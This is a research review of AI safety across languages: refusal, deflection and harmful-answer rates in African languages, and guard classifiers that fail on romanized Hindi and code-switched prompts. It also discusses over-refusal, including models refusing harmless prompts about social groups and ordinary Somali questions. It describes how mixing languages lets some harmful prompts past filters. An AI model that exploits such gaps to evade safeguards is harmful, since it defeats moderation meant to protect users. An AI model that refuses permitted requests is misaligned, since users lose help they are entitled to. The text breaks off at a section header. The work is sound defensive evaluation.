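| Average of 16 models | 15.8 → 17.2 | 78.1 → 62.7 | 6.1 → 20.1 |

On average, refusals fell by 15.4 points. Deflections rose by 14.0 of those points, and harmful answers by only 1.4. Someone who counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a safety failure would report that failures rose from 22% to 37%. Someone who counted only harmful answers would report almost no change. (The published African averages also differ slightly from the sixteen rows behind them, which average 16.7% for harmful answers, so even the small rise is uncertain.)

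A drop in refusals does not by itself mean that a model gives more harmful answers. Refusal rates fell by about 38 percentage points for both GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-3.5's replies became mostly useless and its rate of harmful answers fell slightly, while Haiku's rate of harmful answers more than doubled.

Grok 3 deflected 50% of the locally written Amharic prompts and gave harmful answers to 13%. Its successor, Grok 4.3, deflected only 27% but gave harmful answers to 18%, probably because it understood more of the prompts. In most other languages, Grok 4.3 improved on both measures.

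### The subject of a request matters as much as its language

Akinode and colleagues conclude that culturally grounded prompts expose more failures than direct translations do. Their detailed results for nine models support this and show the same effect in English. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers across the nine models.

| Harmful prompts | English | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
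| Translated | 5.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 |
| Adapted | 17.0 | 17.6 | 25.4 |
| Locally written | 22.5 | 21.3 | 21.2 |

Moving a request to an African setting roughly tripled the harmful answers in English and doubled them in Swahili. Translating the request into Swahili made much less difference. Models apparently recognise a standard harmful request about as well in Swahili as in English, but have trouble recognising harms specific to a place in either language. But the adapted prompts are richer than the originals, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

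Translating prompts into Yoruba was enough to nearly quadruple the harmful answers. The locally written prompts show no such gap between Yoruba and English, but this doesn't mean the models handled Yoruba safely, because they deflected 24% of those prompts in Yoruba, compared with 8% in English. The researchers also dropped prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which raises the rate of harmful answers in English.

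### What happens when English is mixed in

The code-switched prompts are more natural than most in this field. A model trained for African languages drafted them from three examples per language, and a bilingual speaker of each language rewrote any that sounded wrong. Swahili mixed with English is the closest available stand-in for Sheng. The percentages below show how seven models' replies changed when English was mixed into the locally written Swahili prompts.

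| Model | Harmful answers | Deflections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.8 → 9.6 | 5.2 → 5.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.5 → 18.9 | 6.7 → 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7 → 21.6 | 12.2 → 10.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.1 → 25.1 | 14.3 → 11.4 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 14.6 → 18.9 | 12.8 → 11.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 10.4 → 5.2 | 12.2 → 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 → 30.3 | 49.6 → 7.0 |

With 343 prompts, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so several of these changes could be noise. The pattern is clearer across all six languages, for which *TukaBench* has complete results from twelve models. Deflections fell in ten of the twelve models, usually by 5 to 11 points. Harmful answers fell in eight, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and rose by less than a point in three.

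English words in a mixed prompt seem to help a model understand what the user wants, and most models then refuse more often. GPT-5.2 refused 83% of the locally written prompts in English, 75% in the African languages and 83% in the mixed versions. GPT-5.2, at least, was about as safe with mixed African prompts as with English ones, unlike the three small models that Banerjee and colleagues tested with mixed prompts.

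In the full results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rate of harmful answers over the six languages rose from about 3% to 27%, while deflections fell from 60% to 9%. About half of the lost deflections became harmful answers and half became refusals. If that result is right, the model's near-perfect score in African languages came mostly from not answering.

This explanation may not be right, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro also deflected 22% of harmful prompts in English, which it certainly understands. GPT-4.1 was instructed to label "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive" replies as deflected, so a reply that was cut short would count. Two other models changed in the opposite direction, with average deflections rising by 24 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 points in Qwen 3.5 when English was mixed in. It is hard to see why English words would make a prompt that much more confusing. Gemma 4 gave no harmful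 answers to mixed Swahili but gave them to 19–26% of the prompts in the other mixed languages, which looks more like a fault in the run than a real difference.

Even the sound results may not carry over to Sheng. The bilingual speakers mixed English into translated Swahili, whereas Sheng has many words that belong to neither language and gives some existing words new meanings. A model that uses the English words as a guide would get less help from a message full of such words.

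### What native speakers saw in the replies

All of these rates depend on GPT-4.1's labels. To check those labels, three native speakers of each of six languages labelled replies from five models to the same 50 prompts, 1,500 replies in all. The table shows, in percentages, how often GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of the speakers and how the speakers labelled the replies.

| Language | GPT-4.1 agreed | Refused | Jailbroken | Deflected |
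|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8 | 61.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 |
| Hausa | 69.5 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 9.6 |
| Chichewa | 66.1 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Yoruba | 60.6 | 26.8 | 34.4 | 38.8 |
| Igbo | 57.8 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 51.2 |
| Amharic | 57.0 | 15.2 | 21.6 | 63.2 |

Amharic and Igbo have the fewest harmful answers, but only because the models so often failed to respond to the request. Explicit refusals were rare in Amharic, which is also the only one of these languages with its own script. The three Amharic speakers had trouble labelling the replies, and each chose a different label for 36 of the 250, compared with 10 in Swahili.

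Replacing the judge with a newer model raises agreement only a little. Across the six languages, agreement was 65% for GPT-4.1, 70% for Gemini 3.5 and 68% for Claude Opus 5. Both newer judges did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili.

The speakers' labels suggest that the main results understate the harm. The speakers labeled 33% of the replies harmful and 35% refusals. For the same five models on the full set of prompts, GPT-4.1 labeled 18% harmful and 66% refusals. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, which would explain some of the difference, but GPT-4.1's labels differ from the native speakers' a third of the time, which could easily account for the rest. Nobody did the same check for English, so the true gap between English and the African languages could be much larger than 1.4 points.

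The evidence on Swahili is stronger. The speakers judged that GPT-5.2 refused 80% of the Swahili prompts and answered 16% harmfully. GPT-4.1 refused 84% of the locally written Swahili prompts and answered 11% harmfully.

### When a small model barely knows the language

Deflections might come from a model's poor language skills or from a separate failure of safety training. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, tried to separate the two by also testing harmless prompts. He gave four small open models 100 harmful prompts in both English and Somali, and 50 harmless ones in Somali only. "Unclear" replies were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language, much like deflections. All figures are percentages.

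| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 |

Three of the models could hardly answer any question in Somali, so their lack of refusals is weak evidence about their safety training. Llama complied with 12% of the requests in Somali, but its attack success rate would be 93% if every reply that wasn't a refusal counted as a successful attack.

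Dahir read all 30 replies labelled "complied" and found that only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, so the label overstates the danger. All nine came from Gemma, which was also the best at answering harmless questions and refused the largest number of harmful ones, so better Somali came with both more refusals and more usable harmful answers.

Aya's refusals were almost unrelated to whether a prompt was harmful. It refused 34% of the harmless Somali prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones. A Somali speaker using it would have ordinary questions refused without getting any real protection.

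The gaps in refusal are too large to be chance, but the finer details depend on one person, Dahir, who translated the prompts, checked a sample of the automatic labels and labelled the harmless set himself. Three of the models also ran in a compressed form that may have hurt their Somali more than their English. Small models may also have a deeper problem. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that the internal signal associated with refusal in English was largely absent for harmful prompts in four African languages, except for Swahili in a Llama model.

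### Fewer refusals can be an improvement

A drop in refusals isn't always bad, since models also refuse harmless requests. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", each in English and in machine-translated Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

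Zhang and colleagues class all 169 refusals as false because the prompts asked for nothing harmful. By that measure, GPT-5.2 served Swahili users slightly better. Prompts about race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the refusals. The paper gives the refusal rate for "Black person" as 17.8%, but the figure seems mislabelled. With 50 sentence templates, the rate for any one group should be a multiple of 2%. The figure matches a share of 30 out of the 169 refusals, which would mean that GPT-5.2 declined 30 of the 50 English prompts about Black people.

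Zhang and colleagues think that particular English words trigger these refusals, and that the same ideas in Swahili do not. The absence of refusals in Swahili is striking, but they don't explain how they identified refusals. A search for English phrases would have missed a refusal written in Swahili. They also argue that the result doesn't depend on translation quality. This claim is too strong, because native speakers found errors in the translated names of some groups, and a wrong name might not trigger a refusal.

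The finding doesn't extend to openly harmful requests. In *TukaBench*, GPT-5.2 refused 99 of the 100 translated harmful prompts in English and all 100 in Swahili. If its refusals depended only on English words, the Swahili figure would have been far lower. More likely, GPT-5.2 recognises obvious harm in both languages but is more sensitive in English to the mere mention of certain groups.

TukaBench's harmless prompts are less helpful on this point. GPT-4.1 labeled 72% of GPT-5.2's responses to them in English and 68% in Swahili as refusals, which is surprisingly high for requests that any model should answer. The instructions to GPT-4.1 described the user's prompt as a harmful request, which may have led it to label some good answers as refusals.

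### Larger collections of African test prompts

The largest recent effort is a public competition by GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, and Zindi, an African data-science platform. Between March and April 2026, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 prompts meant to make a model misbehave. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* contains the 4,216 that passed checking. Swahili is the most common language (33.4%), followed by Hausa (21.6%), Yoruba (14.1%), Igbo (9.3%) and Zulu (6.4%), and some prompts mix languages. They cover risks such as misinformation, unsafe medical advice and incitement to hatred.

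The organisers first removed duplicates and had several language models score each entry. They then ran the prompts again and kept only those that reliably produced the harmful reply, as meganomaly (2026) explained for Zindi in *Final Scores Are Live*. The collection therefore can't show how often models fail, because it contains only prompts that caused failures. It is more useful for testing other models.

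The failures also come mostly from specialised African-language models, not the chatbots most people use. The only model that Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) listed for Swahili was Pawa-Gemma-Swahili-2B, which is tiny by current standards. The scoring is also a weakness, because two of the three judges, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, are related to models that did very badly in Somali. Judging a reply may be easier than writing one, and Claude Sonnet settled disagreements, but the three judges are unlikely to have been equally reliable in every language.

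Other projects have begun to collect tests in Swahili. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) used an Android app to gather 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages, including Swahili. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili tasks to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested whether AI agents would assist with fraud or leak sensitive information. The GSMA and Zindi competition accepted 18 languages but not Sheng, so anyone writing in Sheng would have had to enter the prompt as Swahili or as a code-switched variant.

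## Do content classifiers recognise harm in mixed and romanized text?

Content classifiers can fail badly on romanized text. In the most direct test, three guard models that were fairly good at telling hateful English from harmless English did barely better than chance on romanized Hindi. Results for mixed text vary more. Some tools score well on harmful mixed prompts and others score poorly. One comparison found that mixing changed which prompts the tools flagged but barely changed how many.

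### From text to a score, and from a score to a decision

A classifier represents each token of a message as a list of numbers. The network's layers adjust those numbers to fit the surrounding tokens, so *band* can have different numbers in a Hindi sentence and an English one. The last step combines everything into a single number, z, which tends to be higher the more the message resembles training examples labelled unsafe. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z into a score between 0 and 1. A guard model usually writes its verdict as text instead, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as the score.

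The system blocks a message if its score is above a threshold set by the operator. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an English threat gets a z of 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90. The Hinglish version has words and spellings that were rare in the training data, so its z is only −0.4 and its score 0.40. The system lets it through and records it as safe.

A threshold of 0.3 would catch this threat but also flag more harmless messages. Someone who writes *kya gaana hai, maar dala!* is praising a song, although *maar dala* literally means "killed". If that message scores 0.45, any threshold low enough to catch the threat at 0.40 will also flag the praise. Moving the threshold helps only when harmful messages generally score higher than harmless ones.

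Unfamiliar text can also score high. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. Their typical score was 0.03 in French, one of the classifier's training languages, and 0.83 in Portuguese, which was not listed as one. With the same threshold of 0.5 in every language, the classifier missed fewer hateful sentences in Portuguese than in French (25%, against 54%) but flagged more harmless ones (58%, against 42%).

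### Hate speech in romanized Hindi

The same study provides the best evidence on romanized text. Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck, a set of short English test sentences, and its versions in ten other languages, which native speakers wrote or checked. The Hindi version is in Latin letters. For each language, they took about 140 hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. They compared these with at least 418 harmless sentences that look hateful, such as one that quotes a hateful remark to object to it.

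They ran five systems. The simplest flags any sentence that contains a word from HurtLex, a multilingual list of offensive words. The others are the toxicity classifier, two sizes of Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained in 17 languages. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences each system flagged, followed by the percentage of harmless sentences it flagged.

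| System | English | Arabic (Arabic script) | Hindi (Latin letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 39 / 53 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 58 / 52 | 48 / 44 | 81 / 58 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 85 / 41 | 50 / 43 | 28 / 23 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 91 / 26 | 37 / 29 | 23 / 20 |
| PolyGuard | 99 / 61 | 84 / 69 | 60 / 57 |

A useful classifier flags a much larger share of hateful sentences than of harmless ones. The large Qwen3Guard does so in English, but in romanized Hindi it flags 23% of the hateful sentences and 20% of the harmless ones, a difference well within the margin of error. PolyGuard flags more of the hateful sentences in Hindi, but only because it flags more sentences of both kinds.

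Changing the threshold would not fix these models. Sabadin and colleagues also calculated AUC, the chance that a random hateful sentence scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three guard models reached 0.73, 0.84 and 0.87 in English, but all three got 0.54 in romanized Hindi. Individual native speakers reached 0.92 on a comparable measure, so the sentences were not too obscure for people to judge.

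Better models didn't help in Arabic or Hindi either, although average AUC across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large one and PolyGuard. The older style of toxicity classifier beat the others in Hindi with an AUC of 0.64, which was also its best result in any language. It may have had more romanized Hindi in its training data. It still flagged more than half of the harmless Hindi sentences, so an operator could not safely let it block messages on its own.

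The word list produced no false positives in Hindi because its entries are in Devanagari and can't match Latin letters. The large Qwen3Guard also flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. Yet both systems give Hindi speakers the least protection, so false positives alone are a misleading measure of how well they serve each language.

The exact numbers deserve caution for several reasons. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech in general, and hate without offensive words is the hardest kind to detect. Two of the three authors also work for a company that builds moderation systems, although they tested none of its products. More importantly, Arabic in its own script did almost as badly as romanized Hindi, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.59 for the guard models, so the Latin letters may explain only part of the failure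 in Hindi. Testing the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari would show how much of the failure is due to the script.

### Harmless slang

The harmless sentences in this test were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rates are much higher than they would be for everyday messages. They are still a reason for concern about slang, which often shares words with abuse. The English part of HateCheck includes slurs that group members use among themselves in a friendly way, and the small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of these. In an earlier test that Sabadin and colleagues cite, four models wrongly flagged most such sentences but made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing. They attribute the difference to training data, where harmless text often includes swearing for emphasis but rarely includes slurs used in solidarity.

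If that is right, friendly insults and exaggerated threats in Hinglish, Arabizi or Sheng should cause many false positives, since classifiers were trained on even fewer harmless examples of them. Nobody has measured this well. HateCheck covers friendly uses of slurs only in English, and its romanized Hindi sentences don't separate slang from the other harmless types.

Lowering the threshold to catch more harm is also risky, because friends often swear and insult each other harmlessly. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which operators can treat as safe or unsafe. When Sabadin and colleagues counted it as unsafe, the small version flagged 68% of the harmless Hindi sentences, up from 23%, and 78–85% of those in the other ten languages. A platform that used this setting to protect Hinglish speakers from abuse would also block many of their harmless messages.

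### Mixed prompts and their English versions

The result is less dramatic for mixed text that people wrote themselves. In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab wrote prompts that led image generators to produce pictures the students considered harmful. About a fifth of the prompts switched languages within a sentence.

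The researchers translated the non-English parts of the mixed prompts into English with Google Translate. They then ran both versions through two Google tools, the guard model ShieldGemma and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of prompts with each combination of labels.

| Labels | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97 | 74.10 |
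| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13 | 5.27 |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57 | 4.97 |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33 | 15.66 |

The 2.13% figure is therefore ShieldGemma's, and the equivalent for Perspective API is 5.27%. Both look small because most prompts were safe in both versions. As a share of the prompts each tool flagged in English, they are 39% for ShieldGemma and 25% for Perspective API.

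But nearly as many prompts went from being labelled safe in English to unsafe when mixed. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the English versions and 4.9% of the mixed ones, and Perspective API flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. If the comparison covered all of the roughly 4,100 mixed prompts, ShieldGemma flagged about 90 only in English and about 65 only in mixed form. A difference that small could be due to chance.

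Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixed prompts can get past safety filters. Some individual prompts do, and someone who can reword a request several times could exploit this. For ordinary writers, though, mixing languages was almost as likely to add a flag as to remove one, so on this evidence the tools are inconsistent on mixed text rather than generally more lenient.

Machine translation adds some of this inconsistency. In one published example, a prompt asks for an image of a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for rope. Its label changed from unsafe to safe when Google Translate replaced the word with "rope", so the original label was a false positive. A prompt about serving pork in a *masjid* changed from safe to unsafe when the word became "mosque". Both translations are correct, but longer phrases leave more room for error. Google Translate may soften an insult, choose the wrong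 sense of a word or correct a misspelling, and any of these could move a borderline score across the threshold. Working out how much of the 2.13% comes from mixing would require knowing how often the label changes when an English prompt is reworded in English.

The comparison also has no human judgement of whether the text of each prompt was harmful. The organisers had encouraged prompts that looked harmless but produced harmful images. The tools may therefore have been wrong to flag some of the English versions, and in those cases a change to "safe" was an improvement.

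### Why Indi-RomCoM reports much worse results

In Indi-RomCoM, the romanized code-mixing benchmark by Das and colleagues, most of the 19 general language models scored below 50% when labelling text as toxic or non-toxic. The toxicity test had 100 items at each of three levels of mixing in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil.

This is compatible with the small effect in PLACES because the two studies measured different things. PLACES counted how often a classifier's label changed between two versions of a prompt, whether or not either label was right. Indi-RomCoM compared each model's answer with a correct label, and its items included harmless texts as well as toxic ones. Some of a model's errors may therefore have been false positives, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that it missed 55% of the toxic texts.

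Scores below 50% are also suspiciously low. Das and colleagues balanced the two labels, so a program that always answered "toxic" would score about 50%, and poor comprehension alone should only bring a model down to roughly that level. One likely reason for the lower scores is that answers had to match the correct label exactly. The prompts also told models to respond in the same language and script as the input, so a model that obeyed might have translated the label and lost the point. A model that refused to discuss the text would also have lost the point.

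It is unclear whether the toxic texts were code-mixed. According to an appendix, only the labels and explanations were, but the published example of a toxic text is romanized Hindi with an English word in it. The results may also contain errors, because Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical average scores at every level of mixing.

The benchmark's results across all seven tasks suggest a smaller loss for strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% at the highest level of mixing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 61.4% to 54.1%. If toxicity labelling resembles the other tasks, mixing probably lowers such models' accuracy by several points but leaves them able to recognise toxic text.

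### Guard models compared on code-switched attacks

The broadest comparison of dedicated guard models comes from *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven existing tools on two sets of harmful prompts, MultiJail, where each prompt is in a single language, and CSRT, where prompts switch between languages. *BABELSAFE* reports F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A perfect score is 1. The table shows seven of the eleven tools.

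| Tool | One language (MultiJail) | Code-switched (CSRT) |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| DuoGuard | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Nine of the eleven tools did worse on the code-switched prompts, and F1 fell by about 0.2 for all three sizes of Qwen3Guard. If the prompt set contains only harmful prompts, every flag is correct, so precision is 1 and F1 depends only on recall. On that assumption, Qwen3Guard 8B recognised about 39% of the code-switched attacks and PolyGuard about 68%.

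PolyGuard probably got the top score among existing tools, despite its near-chance result in romanized Hindi, because it flags text so readily. It flagged 57–69% of the harmless sentences in every language that Sabadin and colleagues tested, which hurts its results there but would not lower its score on a set made up of attacks. PolyGuard would therefore be a poor choice for a service whose users mostly write harmless Hinglish, unless it turned out to flag far fewer of their ordinary messages.

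CSRT's prompts also differ greatly from normal writing. They are synthetic and can combine as many as ten languages, whereas Hinglish combines two. The results show that many guard models handle language switching itself poorly, but not how often those models would miss harm in real Hinglish or Arabizi messages.

### When the language changes but the script does not

A classifier can fail on romanized Hindi because of the Latin letters or because it is weak in Hindi. Testing languages normally written in Latin letters helps separate these causes. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guard models in ten such African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Each model had to decide whether an assistant had broken a written policy in a conversation. Google Translate produced the African-language versions of both. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to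 100.

| Guard model | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

Most of the models lost a lot of accuracy without any change of script or mixing of languages within a message. An unfamiliar language is therefore enough to cause failures, and romanization would add to them. Error rates varied widely by language. With English policies, they averaged 19% for Swahili and 41% for Ewe, a language of Ghana.

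PolyGuard is again the exception, but its score was already low in English, probably because it applies its own fixed categories rather than the test's policy. Translation errors may also explain some of the losses. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic score to filter out poor translations, but native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages.

Another test mixed languages across parts of the input instead of within sentences. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied guards that approve or block each step an AI agent takes, such as a bank transfer. They translated only the user's request and kept the rest of the record in English, including the step itself, so any change in the verdict came from the request. They also changed only the spacing of the English request to measure how often verdicts changed when the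 wording did not, and subtracted that rate from the rate for translated requests.

Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), translation changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts in French, 4.2% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic. Swahili uses Latin letters and Amharic has its own script, yet their figures are nearly equal, so script seems to have mattered little here. But this is only one pair of languages, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that separating the effect of script from that of the amount of training data would take more.

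The errors went in both directions. With Amharic requests, a small guard, Nemotron Nano 9B, lost 7.4 percentage points of recall, so it let more attacks through. The larger Nemotron 3.5 30B wrongly blocked harmless steps more often, by 5.0 points. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in any of the three languages it was tested in. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts did not change, but they also stayed the same when the researchers removed the request, so this stability is little evidence of how well it understands other languages.

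Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran the control that the PLACES comparison needed by rewording the English requests in six ways, one of which added typing errors. No general-purpose guard changed more than 1.4% of its verdicts beyond the background rate, so ordinary rewording had less effect than translation. However, the typing errors were slips on neighbouring keys in English words, which are much more predictable than the spellings of someone writing Hindi by ear.

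### What the published language lists cover

Classifier makers usually describe coverage as a number of languages. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's makers report 119 languages and PolyGuard's makers report 17, including Hindi and Arabic. These totals don't show which scripts are covered. Both models did little better than chance on romanized Hindi, so an operator can't assume that support for "Hindi" includes Hindi in Latin letters. The training data may be part of the reason, because multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data, and translation into Hindi normally produces Devanagari.

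Perspective API is an exception, since Google's documentation has listed Hinglish as a supported language, with the code hi-Latn, separately from Hindi. It lists Arabic without a Latin-script version and doesn't list Urdu. The PLACES results can't show how well the Hinglish support works, because they combine prompts in Hausa, Kannada, Hindi and many other languages.

The tests have similar gaps. HateCheck's Hindi is only in Latin letters and its Arabic only in Arabic script, so it can't be used to compare scripts within either language. BabelSafe's own benchmark covers thirteen language settings, including Arabic but not Hindi, Urdu or Swahili. None of these studies reports separate results for Roman Urdu, Arabizi or Sheng, so an operator whose users write this way would have to test a classifier on their messages before relying on it.

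## What happens when a user in distress or seeking medical help writes this way?

Models more often miss what the person needs. They miss more signs of suicidal thinking in Roman Urdu than in English, and they make more mistakes when sorting romanized medical messages by urgency. These users are not asking for anything harmful or trying to evade a filter. The two main studies tested how models label messages, not how they reply to users, so it is less clear how much worse the replies are.

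### Signs of distress in Roman Urdu

*Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) presents the Roman Urdu Adversarial Benchmark (RUAB), a set of 400 messages. It has 100 messages for each of four categories: passive suicidal ideation (no longer wanting to live, but without a plan to die), psychological distress, threats or intimidation, and coercion or emotional manipulation. Despite the benchmark's name, none of the messages is written to trick a model.

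Each message comes in English, in Roman Urdu mixed with some English, and in fully romanized Urdu, which makes 1,200 inputs. In a message about feeling overwhelmed by expectations, the mixed version keeps the English words *expectations* and *overwhelmed*, while the fully romanized version uses *tawaqqaat* for expectations and calls them too heavy a burden. Software helped write the sentences, and three bilingual speakers reviewed them all.

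Jamil and Rafi asked seven models whether each message contained any of the four risks and told them to answer only YES or NO. Every message contains a risk by design, so the share of YES answers is the model's recall. The table gives recall in percent for English, mixed and fully romanized text, in that order.

| Model | Passive suicidal ideation | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96 / 89 / 96 | 72 / 76 / 80 |
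| GPT-4o | 96 / 81 / 91 | 53 / 47 / 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95 / 78 / 86 | 49 / 45 / 46 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 97 / 69 / 88 | 72 / 66 / 73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 96 / 62 / 79 | 65 / 52 / 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 / 59 / 77 | 45 / 39 / 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 / 30 / 53 | 40 / 17 / 17 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 81% of the passive suicidal messages in English but only 30% in mixed text. Each figure is based on 100 messages, so the margin of error is up to about 10 points. Chance can't explain the Claude and Grok models' losses on mixed text, but it could explain GPT-4o mini's drop from 96% to 89%.

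All seven models did worse on mixed text than on fully romanized text in this category. This is surprising, because English words seemed to help models follow the mixed African prompts in *TukaBench*. The published example suggests one reason. In English, the writer feels they are "just waiting rather than living". The fully romanized version keeps that contrast in one clause, while the mixed version splits it across two and uses the English word *wait*. A model that relied on that word would detect no sign of distress. The fully romanized sentences also use rather formal vocabulary, which may be closer to the written Urdu in the models' training data.

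The example also shows that the versions differ in more than language. A rephrased hint can be weaker or stronger than the original, yet Jamil and Rafi argue that the losses come directly from linguistic form because the meaning stays constant. They also made the spelling more regular than in real messages, which probably made the Roman Urdu easier to read.

The paper concludes that recall is consistently lower in Roman Urdu than in English for all the models tested, but its overall averages contradict this. GPT-4o mini recognised more risks in both fully romanized and mixed text than in English. GPT-4o recognised more in fully romanized text but fewer in mixed text.

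Excluding the suicidal messages from the averages makes the exceptions clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then has a recall of about 30% in English and 32% in both forms of Roman Urdu, and GPT-3.5 Turbo stays at about a third in all three. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (26% in English, 13% in mixed text and 5% in romanized text) and the non-reasoning Grok (55%, 49% and 38%) get clearly worse in both forms. So the loss common to all the models on mixed text is specific to passive suicidal ideation, the most dangerous category to miss.

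The low scores in English suggest that some of the other messages are poor tests. One coercion example is "A person presents disagreement as unnecessary drama," and a model that answers NO to this isn't obviously wrong. The overall averages therefore include both missed dangers and reasonable disagreements about what counts as a risk.

RUAB has no version in Urdu script, so it can't show whether the models had trouble with the Latin letters or with Urdu itself. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in Urdu, offers some evidence that Latin letters can help. Models' labels were more stable on a Roman Urdu dataset and a mixed Urdu-English one than on any dataset in Urdu script. But the study had only one dataset of each of those two types, the mixed one had emotion labels instead of harm labels, and a stable label can still be wrong.

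### Recognising a risk and responding to it

RUAB can't show how a model would answer someone who sent it one of these messages. The benchmark contains no harmless messages, so GPT-4o mini may have done best on Roman Urdu partly by outputting YES more readily, as PolyGuard probably did on the code-switched attacks.

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages to a helpline express passive suicidal thoughts in mixed Roman Urdu. At 89% recall, GPT-4o mini would find 89 of them. If it also answered YES to 5% of the other 9,900 messages, staff would have 495 false alarms to read. If it answered YES to half of them, staff would have 4,950 and might soon stop paying attention to its alerts. RUAB's results are compatible with either a 5% or a 50% false alarm rate.

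*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports this problem in language models trained on real crisis calls in Levantine Arabic. Two of the models labelled every test call as at risk, so their recall was 100%, but only 52% of their labels were correct.

Jamil and Rafi's instructions also made the task unlike a conversation. They told the models to look for even indirect signs of risk and not to give advice. A chatbot gets no such instructions before an ordinary chat, so it could miss more of these signs. But a model that answers NO in the test might still reply with sympathy in a conversation and ask what is wrong.

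A YES also doesn't guarantee a good reply. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. A YES in RUAB doesn't identify the risk, so a model that mistook suicidal thoughts for everyday stress would get full credit.

The scoring rules could also have exaggerated the losses, because Jamil and Rafi counted empty, malformed and non-committal outputs as misses. A model that ignored the instructions and wrote a kind sentence to the user would probably have scored the same as one that noticed nothing. If models did this more often in Roman Urdu, part of the measured loss would not reflect worse recognition. Jamil and Rafi don't report how many misses came from such outputs.

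### Sorting medical messages by urgency

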